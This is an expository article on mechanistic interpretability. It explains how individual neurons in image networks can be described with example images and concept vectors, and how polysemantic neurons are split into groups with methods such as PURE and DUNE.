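# Explaining individual neurons with example images instead of text

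## What it means to explain a neuron with examples

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "terrier", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. Training adjusts the whole network until its outputs are good enough, but nobody assigns roles to individual neurons, so researchers have to investigate what raises or lowers a neuron's activation. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally, researchers often study neurons one at a time and summarize what they find in an explanation.

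The explanation of a neuron is usually a short text, such as "dogs", but it can also be a set of uncaptioned images that strongly activate the neuron. Such images are common in the literature, mostly as a basis for writing text explanations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper on crowdsourced evaluation, describes several methods that use them this way. For example, MILAN trains a small generative network to describe the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to do the same. Using the images themselves as the explanation takes more care, because a set of images does not by itself yield a prediction of how the neuron will respond to a new image.

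### Neurons and activation vectors

Here, "neuron" covers more than the smallest component of a layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a "unit" as any part of a network that gives a single number for each input and could have a meaning of its own. Single neurons and weighted sums of neurons both qualify. An attention head does not, because it is a larger component that outputs a list of numbers.

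A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same filter at every position of the picture, so one channel gives a grid of numbers. *Feature Visualization*, an article on synthesizing images that activate parts of a network, therefore distinguishes the neuron at one position of the grid from the channel as a whole. To rank images by how strongly they activate a channel, researchers pool the grid into one number per image. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, take the average over all positions, while other researchers take the maximum. If a channel responds to dogs, a small dog in the corner of a large photograph can produce a high maximum and a low average, so the photograph may be among the channel's top images under one method but not the other.

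To study neuron $k$, a researcher runs a collection of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ through the network and records the activation each time. The collection is the probing dataset, and the recorded numbers, in order, form the neuron's activation vector:

$$a_k = \big(f_k(x_1), f_k(x_2), \dots, f_k(x_n)\big),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on input $x$. With 10,000 photographs, $a_k$ has 10,000 entries. If none of them shows a flamingo, the vector holds no information about flamingos.

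### What an explanation should approximate

Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an explanation as a human-interpretable approximation of the function $x \mapsto f_k(x)$, from input to activation. Interpretability matters because no person can learn much from reading the network's own code, even though it computes the function exactly. The approximation also has to be right about the inputs that leave the neuron inactive as well as the ones that excite it. A set of strongly activating images gives direct evidence only about the high end of the function, which is a first reason to expect that the images will need to be supplemented.

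Example images of the usual sort give an "input-based" explanation, which shows what activates the neuron but not what later layers do with its activation. An "output-based" explanation describes how the network's final output changes when the neuron's activation changes. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the two as equally important, and they think an ideal account of a neuron would cover both, perhaps with two different explanations.

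### From a word to a list of numbers

Suppose the explanation is the word "dog", and the probing dataset has four photographs: a terrier, a tabby cat, a street with a dog far in the background, and a bicycle. Ten people look at each photograph and say whether it shows a dog. All ten say yes to the terrier and seven say yes to the street. The share of yes answers, photograph by photograph, is

$$c_{\text{dog}} = (1,\ 0,\ 0.7,\ 0).$$

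A concept vector lists how strongly a concept is present in each input. Suppose a neuron's activation vector is $(9.2,\ 0.4,\ 3.1,\ 0)$. If the concept vector for "dog" is high and low on the same inputs, "dog" looks like a good explanation of the neuron. Many formulas can score this match, and they don't always agree, but all of them need both vectors.

Instead of asking raters, researchers can fill in the vector from a dataset's existing labels, or have a model guess the labels where people have not provided them. Some researchers generate new images from the prompt "dog", enter 1 for those, and enter 0 for every ordinary photograph in the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the ordinary photographs also contain dogs, so some of the zeros should be ones.

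### Why anyone would leave out the word

Some neurons respond to things that have no common name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that at first confused the researchers. Each neuron becomes active when one side of the small image region it covers contains fine detail and the other side contains only smooth, gradual changes. Different neurons in the family respond to different orientations of this pattern. They seem to help find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. The researchers named them "high-low frequency detectors", a phrase nobody would have put on a list of candidate labels beforehand.

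Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) generalize from cases like this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts will match no human word, and even apparent matches will often be loose. They concede that a longer description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but reply that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as descriptions of houses would be if we had no word "house". They propose coining new words rather than showing pictures.

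The high-low frequency detectors support explaining neurons with text about as well as they support using example images. Once Olah and colleagues understood these neurons, one sentence was enough to describe them. But that sentence came only after a good deal of investigation, whereas the strongly activating images were available from the start. The better argument for examples seems to be that nobody has to find the right description first. Whether people predict a neuron's behavior better from images than from words is an empirical question.

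One drawback of example images is that viewers have to work out what the images have in common, which is usually several things. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an early block of an image classifier in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*. The best description they automatically derived from the full images was "underwater". When they cropped the images to the patches that can influence a neuron at that depth, it was "blue". Underwater photographs are generally blue, so both descriptions can fit the same images.

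### Nine images in place of the word

Oikarinen and colleagues use only text explanations, but they say in Appendix B.2 that their framework applies equally to explanations without text, provided there is "some way of generating a concept vector" for them. The word "dog" met this condition easily because the raters all knew English and differed only over a hard case, but there is no such shared convention for what a set of photographs means.

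People can derive different concept vectors from the same example images, as a toy example from the same paper illustrates. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on pets, so its pattern of high and low activations is $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The concept vector for "pet" is identical, while the one for "dog" is $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$, which misses the cat, and the one for "animal" is all ones. If the neuron is instead explained with nine strongly activating photographs, say five of dogs and four of cats, the entry for the bear depends on what the viewer thinks the photographs have in common. Someone who sees nine pets will give it 0, someone who sees nine furry animals with four legs may give it 1, and someone who notices the sofas and carpets may decide according to whether the bear is indoors.

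A complete explanation combines an example set with a similarity rule, a procedure that a person or machine uses to rate how well any new input fits the set. Together they yield a concept vector that we can compare with $a_k$.

Oikarinen and colleagues cite an experiment from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Participants saw nine images that activate a neuron strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other, all without labels, and picked which of two new images activates the neuron more. The rule for using the examples was whatever participants did in their heads, as the experimenters deliberately gave them no strategy. Including weakly activating images was sensible because viewers can learn something about the low end of the function from them. Each answer only ranks two images,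 so getting one value per image from many such answers would take a further step. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the task less strictly, as asking whether a new input is similar to the examples.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A machine can also apply the rule, usually with an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. A popular choice is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on labelling neurons, explains that the two encoders project into one shared space, so a photograph can be compared with a phrase or with another photograph.

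The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result lies between −1 and 1. For $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ it is 1, because they point the same way and differ only in length. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$, and for $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$, which are perpendicular, it is 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

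An image encoder can produce the bear's entry without asking a person for a judgment, by embedding the bear and the nine photographs and comparing the embeddings. The entry still depends on what the encoder's training made it treat as similar. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it may be least sensitive to the graphical patterns that captions never describe.

### Two meanings of "concept vector"

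The term "concept activation vector" has two meanings in the literature. Oikarinen and colleagues use it for their list over inputs. Eight years earlier, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) had introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* for a direction inside the network.

Building a concept activation vector also starts from example images. To capture "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 images from a search engine were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs all of them through the network and records the activations of every neuron in one layer. Each picture is now a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped pictures from the random ones, and the concept activation vector is the arrow perpendicular to that boundary,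 pointing towards the striped side.

A direction in activation space and a list over inputs have different lengths. O'Mahony and colleagues, who use "concept vector" for directions, worked on a layer with 2,048 channels and a probing dataset of 130 images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. A direction in that layer has 2,048 entries, while a list over the inputs would have 130,000. From here on, "concept vector" means only the list over inputs, and a direction in activation space is called a "concept direction".

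A direction can still produce a list of pictures. Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the concept direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead compute the dot product $f(x_i) \cdot v$ of the activations and the direction at each position of the image, then take the mean or maximum over positions. Both methods give each input one number, which is all a concept vector requires.

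This requirement may be too weak. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a direction, and therefore a list. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and discard any concept whose results are inconsistent. The explanation can also be circular if the direction is in the same layer as the neuron. In the extreme case, the direction points along the neuron's own axis, so the list matches $a_k$ perfectly without anyone having understood anything. The condition in Appendix B.2 allows this, but the requirement that an explanation be human-interpretable rules it out.

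Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a third kind of vector in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They embed a neuron's top images with an outside encoder such as CLIP and average the embeddings, which gives one point per neuron in the encoder's space. They found that the average stabilizes at about 30 images.

| Object | One entry for each | Name in the sources |
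|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | input of the probing dataset | "neuron activation vector" (Oikarinen and colleagues) |
| Concept vector | input of the probing dataset | "concept activation vector" (Oikarinen and colleagues) |
| Concept direction | neuron of the layer | "concept activation vector" (Kim and colleagues); "concept vector" (O'Mahony and colleagues) |
| Averaged embedding | dimension of the outside encoder | "semantic embedding" (Dreyer and colleagues) |

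### Neurons with several meanings

The nine images often do not belong together, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They used synthetic images to check for a subtle shared feature and concluded that there was none, because the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. O'Mahony and colleagues examined a layer near the end of a later Inception model and found that most of the neurons they analysed were polysemantic to some degree, including one that responded to apples and to sports scenes.

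A text explanation can fairly easily cover a neuron that responds to several concepts, either by joining them with "or" or by weighting them, as in the "3 × dog + 2 × cat" that *Beyond Top Activations* quotes from an earlier method. With example images, having several concepts causes a problem for the similarity rule. If half of the examples show apples and the other half show something unrelated, a new photograph of an apple will closely resemble only the first half. A rule based on resemblance to the whole set will then give the photograph a middling value, even though the neuron is highly active.

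Sparse autoencoders attack the problem inside the network. The idea behind them is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space, so that a single neuron takes part in many. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to rewrite the layer's activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out its two parts. An encoder (not the image encoder of the previous pages, though the word is the same) turns the layer's activations $e$ into a longer list $z$, in which training forces nearly all entries to be zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum,

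$$e \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m,$$

leaving aside a constant term. Each feature thus has a direction $d_k$, which is fixed, and an activation $z_k$, which changes from input to input. Since $z_k$ is one number, the feature counts as a neuron in the broad sense and has an activation vector like any other.

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee that each feature stands for one thing, as researchers hope, because it optimizes only for accurate reconstruction and few active features, without human judgment. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence so far inconclusive, with some studies finding these features more interpretable than ordinary neurons and others finding them unstable. In their own experiments on image models, the established measures of feature quality did not correlate with one another or with a score that tests whether a text explanation predicts the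 feature's activations. A feature's top images may well be more consistent than those of the neurons it came from, but a person still has to check whether they are.

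## Choosing the example images, and splitting them into groups

A researcher usually builds an example set by keeping the images in the probing dataset that activate the neuron most strongly. The researcher has to decide how many images to keep, how much of each image to show, and whether the most strongly activating images are the right ones to use. If the images show several unrelated things, the researcher also has to decide whether to divide them into groups, one per meaning.

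### How many images, and how strong

The number of example images depends mostly on who or what will use them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave their participants nine strongly activating images, few enough to take in at a glance. MILAN, the captioning method from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), uses 15. Algorithms that sort images into groups need more, often 100 per neuron. A larger set also includes images that activate the neuron less strongly, and Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) note in *DUNE* that it may therefore capture more of the concepts the neuron responds to.

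Showing a fixed number of top images works badly for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to flamingos and the probing dataset contains only four images of them. The top 15 will include eleven images of something else, perhaps pink flowers, and a viewer who sees only the pictures can't tell which ones activated the neuron strongly.

The alternative is a threshold. The formal definition behind MILAN is of this kind: the example set of neuron $k$ is

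$$E_k = \{x : f_k(x) > \eta_k\},$$

every input whose activation exceeds some value $\eta_k$. Here $x$ ranges over all possible image patches, which nobody can list, so in practice MILAN takes the 15 top images and uses the threshold to mark the active regions within them.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applied a threshold more directly. He kept up to 100 inputs that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. If more than 100 qualified, he took the first 100 he found instead of the strongest 100, because he wanted the set to show what the neuron does somewhat below its peak. His inputs were text passages for the language model GPT-2 small, but the rule would work unchanged for images. It works poorly when one input activates the neuron far more than the rest, because hardly any others will reach 75% of that maximum.

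For a channel of a convolutional network, the ranking also depends on how the researcher pools the grid of activations into one number. Besides the average and the maximum, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, consider recording the average together with the standard deviation, since one very active spot and many mildly active ones can have the same average. Their method rescales every neuron in a layer so that its largest absolute activation is 1, then groups inputs with similar activations across the whole layer, rather than starting from top images. Because the groups depend on the whole layer, they reveal patterns that no single neuron would, but they don't explain any particular neuron.

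### Whole photographs, masks and crops

A photograph that strongly activates a neuron usually also contains much that doesn't affect the neuron's activation. One remedy is to add a mask, which researchers make by enlarging the channel's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and highlighting the places where the activation is above a threshold. MILAN sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations.

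A mask shows where a neuron is active, which may differ from what makes it active. The MILAN paper describes a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without animals. The active region is the grass, so a viewer who sees only that region could easily miss the animals and conclude that the neuron detects grass.

Tracing the activation back to the pixels gets closer to the cause. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation, following an earlier proposal by Achtibat and colleagues. The method starts at the position where the channel is most active and treats the activation as a quantity to share out among the neurons of the layer below. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of neuron $j$, it receives

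$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the amount that neuron $j$ has to share out. With an activation of 10 and three contributions of 6, 3 and 1, the lower neurons receive 6, 3 and 1. Each of them then divides its own amount among the neurons below it, and so on until the pixels hold all of it. Dreyer and colleagues blur the resulting map, rescale it so that its highest value is 1, and crop the photograph to the part where the map exceeds 0.01. In the grass example, this procedure should keep the animals, provided they contributed to the activation.

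For the figures in their paper, they also darkened the irrelevant pixels that remained inside the crop. They skipped this step when passing the crops to an image encoder, because dark overlays might be unlike anything in the encoder's training data.

Cropping the example images makes activations harder to predict, because a similarity rule then compares tight crops with whole new photographs. Cropping the new photographs in the same way would make the comparison fairer, but it requires running the neuron on them and tracing its activation back to a region of each photograph. That reveals part of what the explanation was supposed to predict.

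### Images made by optimization

The examples don't have to be photographs. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a researcher obtains by asking which changes to the pixels would raise the neuron's activation, and then making them. The procedure starts from an image $x_0$ of random noise. The researcher runs it through the trained network and records the activation $f_k(x_0)$. The network's own calculus machinery, the same that training uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradient $\nabla_x f_k$, a list saying for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The researcher moves all pixels a small step in that direction:

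$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \, \nabla_x f_k(x_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. After many repetitions, shapes and textures that excite the neuron emerge from the noise.

Without further constraints, the process tends to produce fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Practitioners therefore restrict it, for instance by penalizing very fine detail, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image a little at every step so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The resulting picture of a neuron also depends on which restrictions they choose.

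A synthetic image includes a background object, such as a sofa, only if it helps activate the neuron. But synthetic images are often hard to interpret, especially for polysemantic neurons. O'Mahony and colleagues made one for their neuron that responds to apples and sports scenes, and it showed nothing recognizable. When they optimized for the two meanings separately, one image showed round shapes with a hollow like the one at an apple's stem, and the other showed large green rectangles like playing fields. Dreyer and colleagues used real images in *PURE* because they wanted images like those their encoders had seen in training. Other researchers have compared real and synthetic images in tests with people.

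### How much of the neuron the top images cover

Whichever form the images take, a set drawn from the top of the ranking shows the neuron at its most active. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence on the network comes from those inputs. They removed one neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting its activation to 0, and recorded for each image how the network's accuracy and loss changed. (The loss is the error score that training tries to reduce.) They defined the neuron's impact on image $x$ as

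$$I_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)\big),$$

where $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k$ and $\Delta L_k$ are the differences that having the neuron makes to accuracy and to loss, each as a fraction of the network's total over the dataset. A positive value means that the neuron helps on that image. Top Impact is then the share of the summed absolute impact that falls on the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

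$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the measurement for every neuron in the network, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Images included, from the top | First layer | Last block of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
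| 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses account for 0.258% of the average neuron's impact. Each matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, but their total share is small because they make up only 0.03% of the images.

The top images' small share of the impact matters because the remaining images often show different things. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of some neurons into eight equal intervals and looked at which classes of image fell into each. Neuron 140 in the last block responded to birds throughout the range, but to different kinds at different strengths. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. An example set made from its top images would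 show winter sports and leave out the dogs.

The percentages may be misleading. Top Impact adds up absolute values, so thousands of images on which the neuron barely changes the loss can outweigh a few on which it changes the network's answer. It also measures the neuron's effect on the network's output, whereas example images are supposed to explain what activates the neuron.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe another problem with removing neurons. Many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so when one is removed, others compensate and the measured effect understates its role. Gandelsman et al. instead isolated the part of a neuron's effect that reaches CLIP's output through the later attention heads. For each neuron, this part was significant on fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy dropped clearly when they replaced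 this part with its average value for the 100 images where it was largest, but only a little when they replaced it for all the other images.

That is much more concentrated than in ResNet-50, where the top 2% of images carried only about a tenth of the impact. The networks and effects differ, and Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the size of the effect instead of by activation, so it is hard to say how far the results conflict. Even going by the CLIP figure, a collection of 50,000 images could contain several hundred that matter for a given neuron. Fifteen pictures could represent those several hundred well if they were all similar, but someone who sees only the top 15 can't check whether they are.

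Top images are also a poor basis for checking an explanation. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, notes that checking a description against only the most activating images measures only recall, the share of the neuron's strong responses that the description covers. The description "animal" has perfect recall for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because the check leaves out images of cats, which don't activate the neuron.

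The remedy is to draw images from the neuron's whole range of activations. Drawing them uniformly at random is inefficient, because most concepts are rare and a small sample may contain no instance of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore made an image more likely to be selected if the neuron's activation and a model's guess about whether the image showed the concept were both far from average, then corrected for the uneven sampling. This method reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer images. When no guess about the concept was available, sampling in proportion to the square of the standardized activation still did much better than uniform sampling.

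They used these samples to test text explanations, but a sample drawn this way, with the activation printed under each picture, could also serve as the example set. It would contain many images that activate the neuron strongly and some that activate it less, and for neuron 136 it would probably include a few dogs. The set would be less tidy, and viewers would have to infer a graded response from it instead of a common theme.

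### Neurons driven by absence

Some neurons become more active when something is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept to that image lowers the neuron's activation. They show that a network can form such a neuron by combining a negative weight on a lower neuron that detects the concept with a positive contribution from elsewhere.

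Suppose a neuron computes $3b - 4l$, where $b$ and $l$ measure how strongly the features of two dog breeds, the Border Collie and the Leonberger, are present. A Border Collie with $b = 2$ and $l = 0$ gives 6, and a bicycle gives 0. The top images are all Border Collies, so the neuron looks like a Border Collie detector, and a viewer would expect it to be active on a photograph of both dogs. But with $b = 2$ and $l = 2$, the result is $-2$. Adding more Border Collie photographs wouldn't reveal this, because the Leonberger is absent from all of them.

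The same goes for feature visualizations, because an optimizer that maximizes the activation keeps the suppressing concept out of the image. Hesse and colleagues propose also collecting the image patches with the lowest activations, or optimizing an image to minimize the activation. In the example, this would show the Leonbergers.

This works only if the researcher records the activation before ReLU, a function that many networks use to replace negative values with 0. After ReLU, the bicycle and the Leonberger both have activation 0, and the "lowest" images are an arbitrary selection from all the images tied at 0. Hesse and colleagues make this point about the linear explanations of Oikarinen and Weng, which cover the whole activation range but use the values after ReLU. A concept that suppresses the neuron then looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

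They first tried the idea on a tiny network that they built by hand, so they knew the right answer. It receives two consecutive video frames, and one of its outputs subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion. The most activating patch for that output showed only left-to-right motion, which is half of the explanation. The least activating patch showed the other half, right-to-left motion.

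To see whether networks trained on ImageNet do anything similar, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activate each neuron in the final layer before the classifier and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. They compared patches that activate the neuron most, patches that activate it least, and random patches, which control for the effect of pasting in any patch. The table gives the average activation for two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and one transformer, ViT-B/16.

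| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, a small patch in a corner removed most of the neuron's activation on the images that had excited it most. This is good evidence of active suppression, because the rest of the image was still there. The transformer showed a similar but much smaller effect. Hesse and colleagues also inspected important channels of ResNet-50 and repeatedly found channels that combined the presence of one class's features with the absence of a closely related class's features, as in the pair of dog breeds above. They present three illustrative cases, so it is unclear how common this pattern is.

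Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion came with a colorful patch. A standard correction discourages the network from using the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. The corrected network still classified only 17% of malignant lesions correctly when a patch appeared next to them, apparently because it had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Discouraging this as well raised the figure to 43%. They found the problem by tracing outputs back to pixels, without example sets. A set of images that strongly activate the "malignant" output would have missed it, because the images would have shown lesions without patches and few viewers would have noticed that the patches were missing.

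Adding a second row of images from the bottom of the neuron's activation range can therefore help. Participants in Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's study saw such a row. The second row complicates the similarity rule, because a new image can resemble the examples in the top row, the bottom row, both or neither.

### One group per meaning

The top images may fall into several kinds. If a neuron responds to both apples and sports, it makes sense to sort its top images into two groups and treat each as a separate example set. Sorting by hand is slow and subjective. Clustering algorithms do it automatically, given some measure of the distance between any two images, and the methods differ mostly in which measure they use.

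O'Mahony and colleagues proposed one such method in 2023. They take a neuron's top 100 images and describe each by the pooled activations of the whole layer, a list of 2,048 numbers. They compute the straight-line distance between every two lists. Agglomerative clustering then starts with every image as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups, until no two are closer than a chosen threshold. They use k-means to sort the images again into the resulting number of groups, each around a central point. This makes it easy to discard images far from every center. They also discard groups with fewer than five images. Finally, they average the activations within each remaining group to get a concept direction.

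For the neuron that responds to apples and sports, the first pass found three groups, but the third had only three images, which shared a net-like pattern, and was too small to keep. After outliers were removed, 52 of the 100 images were left. The two remaining groups looked much cleaner than the original set, but partly because nearly half of the neuron's top images were no longer in the explanation.

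O'Mahony and colleagues then searched their dataset for the images that lie furthest along each concept direction and showed some of them to eight people, three of whom were domain experts. Four questions asked participants to spot an intruder from a different group, and everyone answered all four correctly. Participants also agreed with proposed labels 97% of the time. These results support the claim that the groups are coherent, but eight people and a handful of questions can't support much more. Participants judged the top images for the new directions, not for the original neuron, so the results don't show whether these images explain the neuron.

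A weakness of the method is that the activations of a whole layer reflect everything in the photograph. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron for vegetation on the horizon, whose top images also contain airplanes or boats. Other neurons in the layer respond to those objects, so two photographs can be far apart even though this neuron responds to the same thing in both. Their method, PURE, groups images by how the neuron's activation came about. Dreyer and colleagues assume that a polysemantic neuron is where several circuits meet, and that each circuit is a chain of connected neurons that together detect one thing.

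In an invented example, a neuron receives input from four neurons in the layer below, which respond to snouts, dark backgrounds, lips and sky. Their weights are $w = (2, 1, 2, 0)$, and the neuron's activation is the weighted sum of their activations $h$. Multiplying each weight by the matching activation, without adding up the products, gives a vector of the four inputs' contributions.

| Photograph | Lower activations $h$ | Contributions | Activation |
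|---|---|---|---|
| Boar under open sky | (4, 1, 0, 7) | (8, 1, 0, 0) | 9 |
| Boar in a forest | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (8, 1, 0, 0) | 9 |
| Lipstick | (0, 1, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 8, 0) | 9 |

The neuron's activation is 9 for all three images, so it can't separate the boars from the lipstick. The activations in the lower layer can, but they also differ between the two boars because of the sky (their cosine similarity is about 0.51). The contributions are identical for the two boars, since the neuron gives the sky a weight of 0, and they have almost nothing in common with those for the lipstick.

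For each of the 100 top images, PURE computes a vector of the lower neurons' contributions to the upper neuron's activation. Each contribution is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the upper neuron's activation changes with it. K-means then divides the vectors into groups. The center of each group represents a "virtual neuron", and PURE assigns a new image to the group whose center is closest to the image's vector.

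Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the layer before the classifier in three ResNet models. It split one neuron's example images into lipstick and boars. For a broader evaluation, they embedded the cropped images with CLIP and compared distances within groups to distances between groups. PURE separated the images better than grouping by the layer's activations did, and nearly as well as grouping by embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder they treated as the ideal for visual similarity. All these comparisons used an encoder to measure similarity, and they leave tests with people to future work.

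Foote arrived at nearly the same measure in the same year for language models. His "neuron embedding" of an input is the entry-by-entry product of the neuron's input vector and its weights, which is the contribution vector in the example. He groups the inputs by cosine similarity, merging groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. Across the neurons of GPT-2 small, the weighted vectors gave groups that were tighter and farther apart than the unweighted ones did. The median distance was 0.21 rather than 0.31 within groups, and 0.73 rather than 0.63 between them. He used no human ratings or images, although the product is just as easy to compute in a vision model.

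His most useful finding for anyone who relies on small example sets is a neuron with one common meaning and one rare one, at a ratio of almost 50 to 1. Fifteen examples drawn at random from this mixture would include the rare meaning only about a quarter of the time, and nine examples would include it about one time in six. Otherwise, viewers would see a consistent set and have no reason to look further.

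These methods split the example set but leave the neuron as it is, so the apples alone can't later account for an activation vector that is also high on sports. DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, splits the neuron as well. It scales the contribution vectors of the top inputs to equal length, groups them, and replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. Each incoming weight goes to the group in which it clearly matters most, or is divided equally if no group stands out. In the example above, the boar subunit would get the weights $(2, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and the lipstick subunit $(0, 0.5, 2, 0)$. On a photograph of a boar, their values are 8.5 and 0.5, which add up to 9. On every input, the sum equals the original neuron's value before a function like ReLU is applied, so the network behaves as before. Each group of images now has its own neuron, with its own activation vector to compare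 against.

Bağcı and colleagues report that their subunits are at least as coherent as those of the best competing methods on several models, including DINOv2. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, only approximate the original layer. The subunits are still not perfectly clean, as the 0.5 in the example shows.

### How many groups

Clustering will divide any set of images, even if they all share one meaning, so the number of groups matters a lot. *PURE* used two groups for most experiments. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons with three meanings, and using two groups for these left some of the meanings mixed together, which is the problem splitting was meant to solve.

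Using too many groups can separate images that belong together. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of groups from two to five, images within a group generally became more alike. This is almost inevitable because smaller groups have less room for variety, so similarity within groups can't be used alone to choose the number. The distance between groups often shrank too, a sign that the algorithm was separating images that belonged together. Dreyer and colleagues concluded that most of the neurons had more or less one meaning. In ResNet-50, dividing the images into groups brought a large improvement for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons they examined.

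O'Mahony and colleagues had found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they looked at, but they used different networks and a different standard for what counts as a separate meaning. In their method, that standard depends on a distance threshold, which they set to 15 for the layer they studied and say needs tuning for other layers. For example, one of their neurons responds to underwater scenes. At one threshold, its images form two groups, one of coral and similar scenes and one of scuba divers, which merge at a higher threshold. O'Mahony and colleagues consider this an advantage because users can choose how fine a division they want, but it also means that the number of meanings found for a neuron depends partly on the threshold. For this reason, Foote keeps the full tree of merges, so that readers can see which groups are closely related and which are unrelated.

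Recent methods often use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clumps of points and leaves out stray ones. Bağcı and colleagues prefer it to k-means because it works out the number of groups from the data. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies it to the text segments that activate a neuron of the language model Llama, and illustrates the result with one neuron whose segments form clearly separate clumps. Someone still has to decide how large and how dense a clump must be. A rare meaning with two examples out of a hundred may end up among the strays, as the net-like images did in the earlier method.

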